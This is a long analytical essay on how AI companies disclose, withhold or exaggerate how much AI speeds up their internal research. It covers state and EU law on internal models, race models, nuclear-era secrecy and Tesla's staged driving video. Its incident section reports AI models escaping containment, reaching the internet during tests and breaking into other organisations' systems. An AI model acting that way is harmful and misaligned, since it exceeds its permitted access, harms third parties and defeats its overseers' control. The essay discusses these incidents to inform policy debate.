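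Anthropic has a reasonable basis for trusting METR more than a committee. It can bind an evaluator by contract and sue over a leak. Members of Parliament and of Congress have legal protection for what they reveal in official proceedings, so nobody could sue a member who read a training recipe into the record. That is a good reason to negotiate how the committee sees the evidence, perhaps in a reading room with the most technical pages removed, but a weak reason to show it nothing. Byrne asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

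## Models used only inside the company and the laws that reach them

METR could study Anthropic's unreleased models, but most outsiders have to wait for a release, and some models are never released. By December 2026, laws in California and the European Union covered some internal use of models, and New York's was about to take effect. None of these laws expressly requires a company to report how much AI speeds up its research.

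### How a delay distorts the public record

When a company releases a model, research groups run benchmarks on it, customers find out what it gets wrong, and rivals compare it with their own models. If only the company's staff can use the model, outsiders can learn about it only from the company's statements and from leaks.

Outsiders can misjudge a company's pace of progress when the delay before release changes. Suppose a company's models improve by 20 points a year on a capabilities index, and each comes out two months after training ends. Outsiders see the same rise of 20 points a year, two months late. If the delay grows to eight months over the course of a year, the models released that year represent only six months of progress. Outsiders see a rise of 10 points and conclude that the pace has halved. When the delay shrinks again, the public scores will jump even if the pace inside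 the company has not changed.

Anthropic's scores show that unreleased models can matter, since including them raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

### What employees told Axios

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 24 November 2026) cited more than two dozen sources who said that Anthropic and OpenAI had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could release these models safely, because the models were so hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to deploy future frontier models only internally, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

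OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Longer safety checks may be wise, but they delay releases further, so they can distort the public record as much as deliberate secrecy does.

The sources were anonymous, and Mills gave no scores, so readers can't tell how much more powerful the models were. Saying that a model is too powerful to release can also be good publicity, and Anthropic's shares had begun trading only five days earlier. But some of the employees said they feared that executives would put profits before safety, which a company would not want publicized.

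Some of the evidence was already public. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model had helped with hundreds of other proofs. A proof is unusually good evidence because mathematicians can check it without access to the model. But it doesn't show how much faster the company's own research is going. Outsiders also learned of unreleased models when one was involved in a break-in at another company. A model that doubled the pace of research could stay unknown for much longer if it didn't solve a famous problem or take part in an attack.

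### What California and New York require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) and New York's *S. 8828*, the final version of the RAISE Act, share most of their wording. The EU's AI Act works differently, and lawyers disagree about whether it covers internal use.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
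| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |
| Reports on internal use | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments, normally every three months, to the Office of Emergency Services | The same, to a new office in the Department of Financial Services | Disputed |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay", to the Commission's AI Office |
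| Highest penalty | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of yearly sales |
| Duty to report research acceleration | None | None | None expressly, but the Commission can ask |

Under both state laws, a company "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to third parties. It must then publish a report on the model's risks, but no such report is required for a model that only its staff use. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that the company must also publish a safety framework that covers internal use, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The summaries the company sends to the state are confidential, so they may inform officials but not the public.

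These duties concern *catastrophic risk*, which both laws define as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only harm to which a model contributes in one of a few listed ways, such as helping to make a weapon or escaping its developer's control, and faster research is not one of them. A company might decide that faster research makes a loss of control more likely and include it in a summary, but the laws leave that judgement to the company.

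The limit of 10²⁶ operations creates another gap. According to Kaplan's December post, most of the Claude models released in 2026 fall below it. If Kaplan counted computing power as the laws do, including reinforcement learning and other later training, those models aren't legally frontier models. Anthropic still has duties if it has trained even one larger model, but the duty to report on internal use applies only to models above the limit. Faster research would widen this gap by reducing the computing power needed to reach a given capability. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, a company can match a model that took 2 × 10²⁶ operations with about 0.7 × 10²⁶.

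Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large companies, about whether they follow their own frameworks. A false figure for research acceleration would probably not break either rule unless the company had linked acceleration to catastrophic risk or to its framework. If a company put an acceleration threshold in the framework the law requires, falsely denying that it had crossed the threshold could be a violation. A company can avoid this liability by leaving the threshold out, so the rule may discourage the most useful commitments.

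Enforcement of SB 53 is likely to be weak. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law does protect employees who report violations or serious dangers. But its maximum penalty, which BillTrack50 gives as $1 million, is about 1/80,000 of what Anthropic raised from its share sale.

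Companies may remove trade secrets from the documents these laws make them publish, but they must describe and justify each cut as far as secrecy allows and keep the full text for five years. METR's November assessment was probably not such a document, so Anthropic could cut text from it without meeting those conditions.

The federal government may try to block the state laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. But an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act's final amendments in March 2026. The amendments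 give the state's financial regulator broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The regulator might use that power to ask for better evidence about internal use.

### The European research exemption

The AI Act's duties apply to models that a company places on the EU market. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The law firm Weil, in *Are you a GPAI model provider*, concludes that the act generally does not cover a model used only internally, unless the model is essential for providing a product or service, or it affects people's rights.

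Supporters of wider coverage point to the act's *Recital 97*, which repeats the exception for internal use but adds that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations". Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves. According to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025), the Commission also considers a model's life to begin with its main pretraining run, which suggests that some duties start long before release. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) sets out four readings under which the act would apply to internal deployment, and treats the exception for scientific research as a particularly complex obstacle.

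A company's own claims about acceleration could affect this argument. If it tells investors that an unreleased model writes most of the code for its products, the Commission could reply that the model is essential for providing those products. The company could answer that people would have written the code without the model, only more slowly. No court has to accept either argument, but a cautious lawyer might advise the company to describe the model's contribution modestly.

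The code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the act, comes closer to addressing research acceleration. Companies that sign it agree to consider a model's ability to automate AI research when they look for systemic risks, and to send the AI Office a report on each such model they bring to market. But the code doesn't require them to measure acceleration, and the report is due around the time of release, when staff may already have used the model for months.

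### Investigations and pauses after incidents

The Commission began testing the limits of the act because AI models had broken into computer systems, not because AI was speeding up research. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic reported that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations. In September, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*).

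*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the AI Office documents, but the office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission would confirm only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

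Some lawyers argue that the research exemption puts these tests outside the Commission's authority. People familiar with the inquiry told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Whether a model is used only internally matters here because, as Andrš (2026) notes in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that OpenAI had to report this incident but that companies may not have to report future ones.

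If the Commission's view prevails, the Commission will have a stronger basis for asking companies what their unreleased models do in research. It can fine companies for giving misleading answers to formal requests or breaking the act's other rules. The maximum fine is 3% of yearly sales, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion, which would be a far stronger deterrent than the American penalties. But these fines would not cover an exaggerated claim in a newspaper interview.

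OpenAI's pauses also became public after incidents. On 18 August, the month after it disclosed the Hugging Face attack, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning. It stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited internet access, as it explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* in November. Pausing is expensive, so it is better evidence of concern than a promise. But by then OpenAI also had regulators to reassure, and outsiders can't know whether it would have disclosed the models if nothing had gone wrong.

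The August restrictions produced some evidence about research as a by-product, because OpenAI reported how much of its computing moved to other models. But incidents mainly show which models are hard to contain, and a model could speed up research enormously without trying to escape.

### How each trigger changes what companies do

A rule that applies when a model is released gives a company more reason to keep the model internal. Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $500 million but cost it $460 million, because rivals could distil the model and customers would use chips that researchers need. The company would gain $40 million by releasing it, but if release also triggers duties that cost $50 million, the company does better to keep it internal. Such duties matter most for models that are nearly as valuable inside the company as outside, and those are often the ones that help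 most with research.

The reports that California and New York require at release are a much smaller burden than that, so they probably keep few models off the market. Requiring a licence or a long official review could have a larger effect.

A rule that depends on what a company finds in its own studies gives the company a reason not to do them. Suppose a study of research acceleration would cost $1 million and give managers information worth $10 million. Without legal duties, the company would do the study. But if there is a 30% chance that the study will trigger duties costing $50 million, its expected cost rises to $16 million, which is more than the information is worth, so the company skips it.

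The state laws have a mild form of this problem. A company must submit a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so if it makes no assessment, it has nothing to submit. It can't skip assessments altogether, because it must publish and follow a framework for assessing these risks, but it writes the framework itself and can make the assessments narrow. The ban on misleading statements also exempts those made reasonably and in good faith, and a company can more easily claim good faith if it never measured what it is describing.

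Companies need some measurements to run their research, so they can't avoid collecting data altogether. Regulators could therefore ask for the same few facts on fixed dates, whatever they show: when staff gained access to each new model, how much computing power went into it, and how it scored on an agreed index. The AI Act already has one duty of this type. *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) reports that a company must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets the threshold for systemic risk. That threshold depends mainly on computing power, which a company can count without judging how dangerous the model is. A company could still try to stay just below it, and the count would not show how much AI had helped with the research.

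### Whether companies can afford to wait

Commercial pressure should limit how long a company keeps its best model to itself. Training is expensive, an unreleased model brings in no sales, and a rival may release something as good within months. OpenAI withheld the largest version of its GPT-2 model in February 2019 for fear of misuse, but released it that November. Staff also talk, as the Axios report shows. On this view, outsiders will soon see most of a company's progress, and a company that understated it will look foolish.

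Companies face pressure to release their models, but that pressure is weaker if they can earn money from a model without releasing it. Some of the people Mills interviewed expect companies to keep their strongest models in-house and offer outside access through products for business, science and mathematics. A company can also sell a smaller model distilled from the one it keeps. Customers would then see some of the progress but not the best model, and even a full release would not show how much of the improvement came from AI.

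A delay of months between training a model and releasing it can also be too long. Suppose a company's pace doubles from 14 points a year to 28, and outsiders are convinced only when released models are 7 points above the old trend. The company's newest models reach that level after six months. If the company releases each model two months after training it, outsiders are convinced after eight months, by which time the company has made as much progress as it would have made in 16 months at the old pace. If the delay is eight months, outsiders are convinced after 14 months, and the company has made progress that would have taken 28.

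## Silence to avoid a race or a state takeover, from nuclear fission to AI

A company may also hide a speed-up because it fears what others would do if they knew. Rivals might neglect safety to keep up, or a government might take control of the technology. Some nuclear physicists had a similar fear of rivals in 1939. Their letters and papers have since become public, so historians can trace what they withheld and what effect it had.

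### Szilard's campaign

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began thinking about nuclear *chain reactions* in 1933. In a chain reaction, a particle splits a nucleus, which releases two more particles that can split two more nuclei, and so on. Szilard patented the idea in 1934 and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises a case study of Szilard, the patent didn't keep the technology secret or interest the military.

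In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that other scientists had split uranium. Whether a chain reaction was possible depended on whether each split released enough neutrons. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on that question secret. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Both men thought they were being cautious, Fermi by playing down an unlikely possibility and Szilard by assuming the worst and preparing for it.

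On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, who led a rival group in Paris, that he might later send a cable proposing secrecy. Two days later Fermi also wrote to Paris, mentioning his work on fission but not secrecy, so the French had good reason to expect him to publish first. Weeks passed without a cable, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Szilard kept trying, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons released per fission. By early April he and his friends had won over a laboratory in Washington, the editor of the main American physics journal and leading physicists in Britain. Under their plan, physicists would still send papers to journals, to establish who was first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

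Joliot-Curie refused. He believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep to a pact that, as far as he knew, only two refugees were promoting. He also thought the papers would reach Germany anyway, and an inaccurate American press report had given him the impression that the main facts were already public. Another reason was that his group might struggle to fund its work on nuclear power if others published first.

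The plan failed because one group, the French, refused to take part. On 22 April they published their estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Scientists in Britain and Germany, and perhaps in the Soviet Union, then alerted their governments, which began to support nuclear research.

### What silence hid from Germany and revealed to the Soviet Union

A year later the physicists did keep an important result secret. A reactor needs a *moderator*, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. In spring 1940 Fermi and a student, Herbert Anderson, found that carbon absorbs very few. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but he kept quiet after George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist who had thought secrecy hopeless in 1939, also asked him to.

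Later that year German scientists measured carbon themselves and got a figure that was much too high. They gave up on graphite, a form of carbon, and turned to heavy water, which contains a rare form of hydrogen. They never obtained enough heavy water. A published American figure could have exposed the German mistake, though the American silence did not cause it. Weart thinks publication might conceivably have changed the course of the war.

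Historians disagree about this. Mark Walker's *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989) points out that another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, traced the bad result to impurities in the graphite. The army then judged that sufficiently pure graphite would cost too much compared with heavy water from Norway. If Walker is right, the army would have learned little from the American figure.

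Szilard also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to delay a paper predicting that reactors could make the element later named plutonium. In June 1940, however, two physicists at Berkeley published the first step of that process because they had not seen its connection with bombs. Protests over their paper helped the physicist Gregory Breit persuade journal editors to send fission papers to a committee before printing them. Within weeks, without government involvement, the committee controlled what American physicists published about fission. By then Germany was defeating France, and scientists who would have rejected censorship six months earlier accepted it.

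Their silence, however, alerted the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov. In 1942 he searched the journals and found that nobody in America, Britain or Germany had published on fission for two years, according to the Linda Hall Library. He concluded that physicists there were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. Flyorov had also noticed that his own work was being ignored. JF Ptak Science Books quotes a Soviet colleague, Igor Golovin, who recalled that the lack of an American response to a discovery by Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak helped convince the Soviets that an American bomb project existed.

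Flyorov's reasoning was sound. Suppose he had first put the chance of an American project at 20%. If there was one, silence was almost certain, say 95%. If there was none, two years of silence in such an active field was very unlikely, say 2%. The chance of a project, given the silence, is then

0.2 × 0.95 ÷ (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.02) ≈ 92%.

It is less clear how much the letter mattered. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives more weight to Soviet spies, who had been sending documents from the British project since the autumn of 1941.

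Flyorov could learn from the silence because physicists had published so much before it began. AI companies have never published research acceleration on a fixed schedule, so outsiders learn little from another month without a figure. They would learn more if OpenAI now stopped reporting. The Americans might have fooled Flyorov by continuing to publish harmless papers on fission. A company can do something similar by publishing counts of merged code while withholding its capabilities index.

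### A model of racing teams

Szilard feared that a published result would help a dangerous rival. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, describes a different danger, that news about a rival's strength may lead a team to take more risks.

In their model, several teams compete to build a very powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a skill, c, between 0 and some maximum μ, then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team scores 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. The number e is *enmity*. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

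Take two teams with μ = 1.5 and e = 1, and vary what they know.

When nobody knows any team's skill, including their own, both teams choose a safety level of s = μ/2e = 0.75, so the risk of disaster is 25%. At that level, a team gains as much as it loses by adding a little more safety. An extra 0.01 of safety makes a victory worth 0.01 more, and a team wins half the time, so it gains 0.005. It also lowers the team's chance of winning by 0.01/1.5, and a victory is worth 0.75, so the team loses 0.005.

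When each team knows only its own skill, it chooses a safety level of s = c/(1 + e), which is half its skill. The strongest possible team still chooses 0.75, but every weaker team chooses less because it has to take risks to have a chance of winning. The winner's skill averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk is 50%.

When both teams' skills are known to everyone, the leader can choose a safety level s of at most lead/e, capped at 1. If the skills are 1.2 and 1.0, the leader chooses 0.2, because at any higher level the other team could win by dropping safety altogether. The risk is then 80%. With a lead of 1 or more, the leader can be completely safe. Averaged over all possible skills, the risk is about 52%.

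The table adds the same calculation for teams that consider a rival's safe success half as good as their own.

| What the teams know | Risk of disaster if e = 1 | Risk of disaster if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| No skills | 25% | 0% |
| Their own skill | 50% | 33% |
| Both skills | 52% | 30% |

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that information about capabilities increases the danger. In this example, though, most of the increase comes from teams learning how capable they are, and a company can't avoid knowing roughly how good its own models are. It can choose whether to tell others, but that changes the risk by only two or three percentage points. Publication makes a disaster slightly more likely when enmity is high and slightly less likely when it is lower. The number of teams matters more. Adding a third team would raise the risk from 25% to 50% even if no team knew any team's capabilities,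 including its own.

These results depend on the strong assumptions that one winner takes everything, that safety always slows a team down, and that teams choose once and cannot make agreements. The model also assumes that what teams learn is true. If a trailing company exaggerates its speed-up, a leader whose true lead is 0.5 might think it is 0.1. With e at 1, the leader would then cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.1. The model therefore gives companies a stronger reason not to exaggerate than to stay silent.

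### Openness, and replies to the race model

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that openness about safety techniques and goals would probably do good. He thought openness about science and source code, and possibly about capabilities, could bring competitors so close together that none could take a safety measure that slowed it down without falling behind. A figure for how much AI speeds up research reveals a capability but no method, so it belongs to the category Bostrom was least certain about.

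*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) questions whether racing makes sense. It rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. It argues that supporters of racing overestimate the prize for winning and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. If this is right, a company that announces a large speed-up as proof of its lead may provoke the competition it hoped to discourage.

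It also matters who bears the risk. In Armstrong and colleagues' model a disaster hits everyone, while in *To regulate or not* (2019), a later race model, it hits only the player who behaves unsafely. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behave under the second assumption. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind, without knowing when the race would end. The risk built up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants' taste for risk alone did not explain the unsafe choices, but fear of falling behind and the opponent's behaviour helped to explain them. This supports the idea that news of a rival's progress can make people less careful, although companies, which have boards and legal departments, may behave differently from participants in a laboratory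 game.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing promotes secrecy, and that this secrecy makes it harder for the public to debate the dangers. If so, silence may be the result of a race more often than a way to prevent one.

### The fear of a state takeover

Szilard wanted the government to do more. After he and Albert Einstein helped bring about the first official American uranium committee, Szilard asked it to organise secrecy. In April 1940 an admiral who attended one of its meetings suggested that the scientists censor themselves. AI companies, by contrast, may worry that officials who learn how fast research is going will decide it is too important to leave to private firms.

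In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that AI would automate AI research and compress perhaps a decade of progress into a year or less. He argued that the national security agencies would step in once officials understood what was coming, and that some form of government project would exist by 2027 or 2028. He thought the companies might join it more or less voluntarily, much as defence contractors work with the Pentagon.

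*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, tells a similar story about an imaginary company that keeps its best models for its own research. After Chinese spies steal one of them, American officials discuss nationalising the company, but the president puts off the decision. Mowshowitz calculates that the twofold pace METR found at Anthropic is several months ahead of this scenario. In both forecasts, evidence of research acceleration is part of why the government gets involved.

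Even a small chance of a takeover could give a company a strong reason to stay silent. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. If an announcement raised the chance of a takeover by one percentage point, and a takeover would cost shareholders half the company's value, the expected loss would be about $7 billion.

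In August 2025 the American government took a stake of about 10% in the chipmaker Intel. In June 2026 President Trump said the government might also take shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026). A minority stake would give the government a financial interest in how the companies do, though it is far from a takeover.

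The US government treated Anthropic the most harshly. The company had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, but it would not let the military use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The legal scholar Rozenshtein recounts that on 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a law that can compel companies to supply the government. Lawfare reports that the administration had apparently dropped this threat by that Friday. Instead, it declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, told all federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

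Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two legal powers. A San Francisco judge called the government's supporting record "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The judge found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, according to Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*. But on 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted 2–1 to uphold the designation made under the other power, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

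The dispute shows that the government is willing to coerce a frontier company, but it was about how the military could use Claude, not the speed of Anthropic's research. Four days after the appeals ruling, six companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a one-page accord at the White House. Basu sums up its terms as telling the companies to press ahead, sound optimistic and police themselves. The accord mentions possible future laws but not a takeover.

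Some people openly support nationalising AI companies, and a company that reports a frightening speed-up gives them an argument. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. Adam Thierer replies in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that calls for political control have accompanied every revolution in communications technology.

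No public evidence shows that any company has hidden or understated its research acceleration to avoid a takeover or a race. Both motives are inferences from what companies could lose. Anthropic came closest to admitting such a motive when it said it did not want to speed up the field, but that statement concerned its research methods rather than its pace of progress, and trade secrecy explains it just as well.

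### Executives who publicised the acceleration

The behaviour of two companies in September 2026 also counts against the idea that they feared a state takeover above all. On 6 September, the day OpenAI published its figures on agent use, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay called *An Alien Mind*. According to Mowshowitz (2026), Pachocki expected recursive self-improvement within a few years and said OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. Kahn reports that Pachocki also hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies shared safety standards, and wanted outside auditors and governments to enforce the companies' safety policies.

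Six days later, Dario Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with rivals such as China. Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators this access.

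The essay's "drastically" sounds very different from Anthropic's "not yet by a factor of 2" a month earlier. Both can be true, because the August report only covered the period up to 15 July and "drastically" doesn't specify an amount. The report's purpose was to state whether the company had reached a threshold, while the essay was meant to persuade people to act.

Someone who sincerely believes that a slowdown would prevent a catastrophe may exaggerate with no thought of profit, by choosing the most striking true figure or rounding an uncertain one upwards. Readers who trust the speaker's motives therefore still have reason to check the figure.

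Amodei may also have had reasons within his own company. The New York Times noted that the essay came days after an employee quit over safety concerns, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Calls For AI Slowdown* (2026). The essay may have reassured other worried staff, though the timing alone doesn't show that Amodei wrote it for them.

### Warnings as advertising or as a bid for rules

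Critics of these appeals see commercial motives. A company that says its AI is improving itself dangerously fast is also saying that its AI is very good. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes but objects that all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was then leading the race. The proposals would require rivals to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already has. Karpf also points out that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's share sale.

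The Chinese outlet Huxiu's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* ("We Can't Let Silicon Valley's 'AI Brake' Talk Scare Us", 2026) makes a similar case against Pachocki. It argues that audits and compulsory standards would legally entrench the leaders' position, and that a company that is behind would never catch up if it slowed down. It also says Pachocki's essay contradicts itself by calling for a slowdown while giving the need for defences against dangerous AI as the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly.

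A slowdown can help the leader. Suppose two companies each improve by 20 points a year and one is 10 points ahead, which puts the other six months behind. If both slow to 10 points a year, the gap is still 10 points, but the second company now needs a year to reach the leader's current level. The leader can therefore sell each model for twice as long before its rival matches it.

But the opposite is true if self-improvement makes a lead grow. In the earlier example, a rule limiting everyone to 10 points a year would have kept the lead at 10 points instead of about 34. If Anthropic's business plan depends on self-improvement, as Mowshowitz thinks, a binding limit would greatly harm the company, so asking for one is partly a statement against interest.

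A company risks little by asking for a limit, however, as long as nobody imposes it. Amodei's proposals became more specific in November, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" but still rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. By then Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, which is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Karpf doubts that the evaluators will stay independent without government backing, since they earn a fraction of what Anthropic's staff earn and may end up applying for jobs there.

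OpenAI's conduct is just as hard to interpret. It made a real sacrifice by pausing training twice. Sam Altman also said OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", but Basu notes the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". It accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Next Web reported that the statement's signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

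The accusation describes Anthropic's position fairly, but it doesn't prove that the warnings are insincere. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, every team wants to avoid a disaster, but each cuts safety precautions to keep a rival from winning. A sincere company that distrusts its rivals would therefore race while asking for rules that bind everyone. A company that wanted only publicity and favourable rules could do the same. The two would behave differently if a government proposed a limit on the speed of AI development that hurt the leader more than its rivals, because only the sincere company would have a reason to accept it.

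## Self-driving cars, from staged demonstrations to a withheld video

Outsiders mostly have to infer AI companies' motives, because they have seen few of the companies' internal messages. Self-driving car companies have faced similar temptations for longer. Lawsuits and one serious accident have made some of their internal records public.

### Tesla's demonstration video and its forecasts

In October 2016 Tesla released a video of a Model X driving itself through California streets. A caption read, "The person in the driver's seat is only there for legal reasons." Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted it with the words "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)".

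Five years later the New York Times reported, citing anonymous sources, that Tesla had mapped the route in advance and crashed a car during the filming. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, confirmed this under oath in July 2022. He was being questioned by the lawyer for the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer whose Tesla crashed in 2018, in a lawsuit over Huang's death. According to KSL's *Tesla video promoting self-driving was staged, engineer testifies*, Elluswamy said that the car had followed a pre-mapped route, that drivers had taken over during test runs, and that a test car had hit a fence while trying to park itself. He testified that the aim was "to portray what was possible to build into the system". The video's caption was in the present tense, but Musk reportedly told staff the publicity would present what the car would be able to do in future, according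 to The Drive's *Elon Musk Personally Oversaw Staged Tesla Autopilot Video*.

Even genuine footage of a successful drive is weak evidence that the car is reliable unless viewers know how many attempts were made. If a car can complete a route unaided one time in ten, a crew that films twenty attempts has an 88% chance of recording at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰). Viewers would likewise need to know the number of attempts behind a recording of an AI agent completing a research project.

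Musk's forecasts also proved too optimistic. In 2016 he said a Tesla would drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017, and in 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis the following year. Neither happened. Tesla stood to gain from optimistic forecasts, since it was selling a "Full Self-Driving" option, which cost American buyers $15,000 by September 2022. But the errors don't prove that Musk was insincere, because General Motors and Ford also missed their dates for driverless services.

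California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) eventually found that the terms "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading, according to its announcement, *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). Tesla had also advertised trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", which its cars could not make. Tesla argued that the DMV had known about the names for years. The administrative judge was not persuaded, and wrote that Tesla was following "a long but unlawful tradition of intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30 day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026). The judge proposed a 30-day suspension of Tesla's licences to make and sell cars. The DMV instead gave Tesla 60 days to change its marketing, and Tesla complied.

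Tesla did better in court in October 2026. An American appeals court threw out an order that had let Californian buyers sue as a group, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026). The buyers had not proved that they had all seen the same statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. Two weeks later a court in Seoul rejected refund claims from 88 owners, holding that Tesla had never promised driving without human involvement (Colliander, *Domstol*, 2026).

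These decisions are compatible because they addressed different questions. The DMV considered whether the wording was misleading, the Seoul court considered what Tesla had promised, and the appeals court decided only whether buyers could sue together. The decisions suggest that ambiguous wording can help a company both when it sells the product and when customers sue.

### How to improve a safety figure without driving better

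Outsiders had some evidence of Tesla's progress by early 2017. Companies testing self-driving cars in California had to report every *disengagement*, meaning each time the system switched off or a human took over because of a failure or a danger. Tesla's report for 2016, the year of the video, listed 182 disengagements in 550 miles, or about one every three miles.

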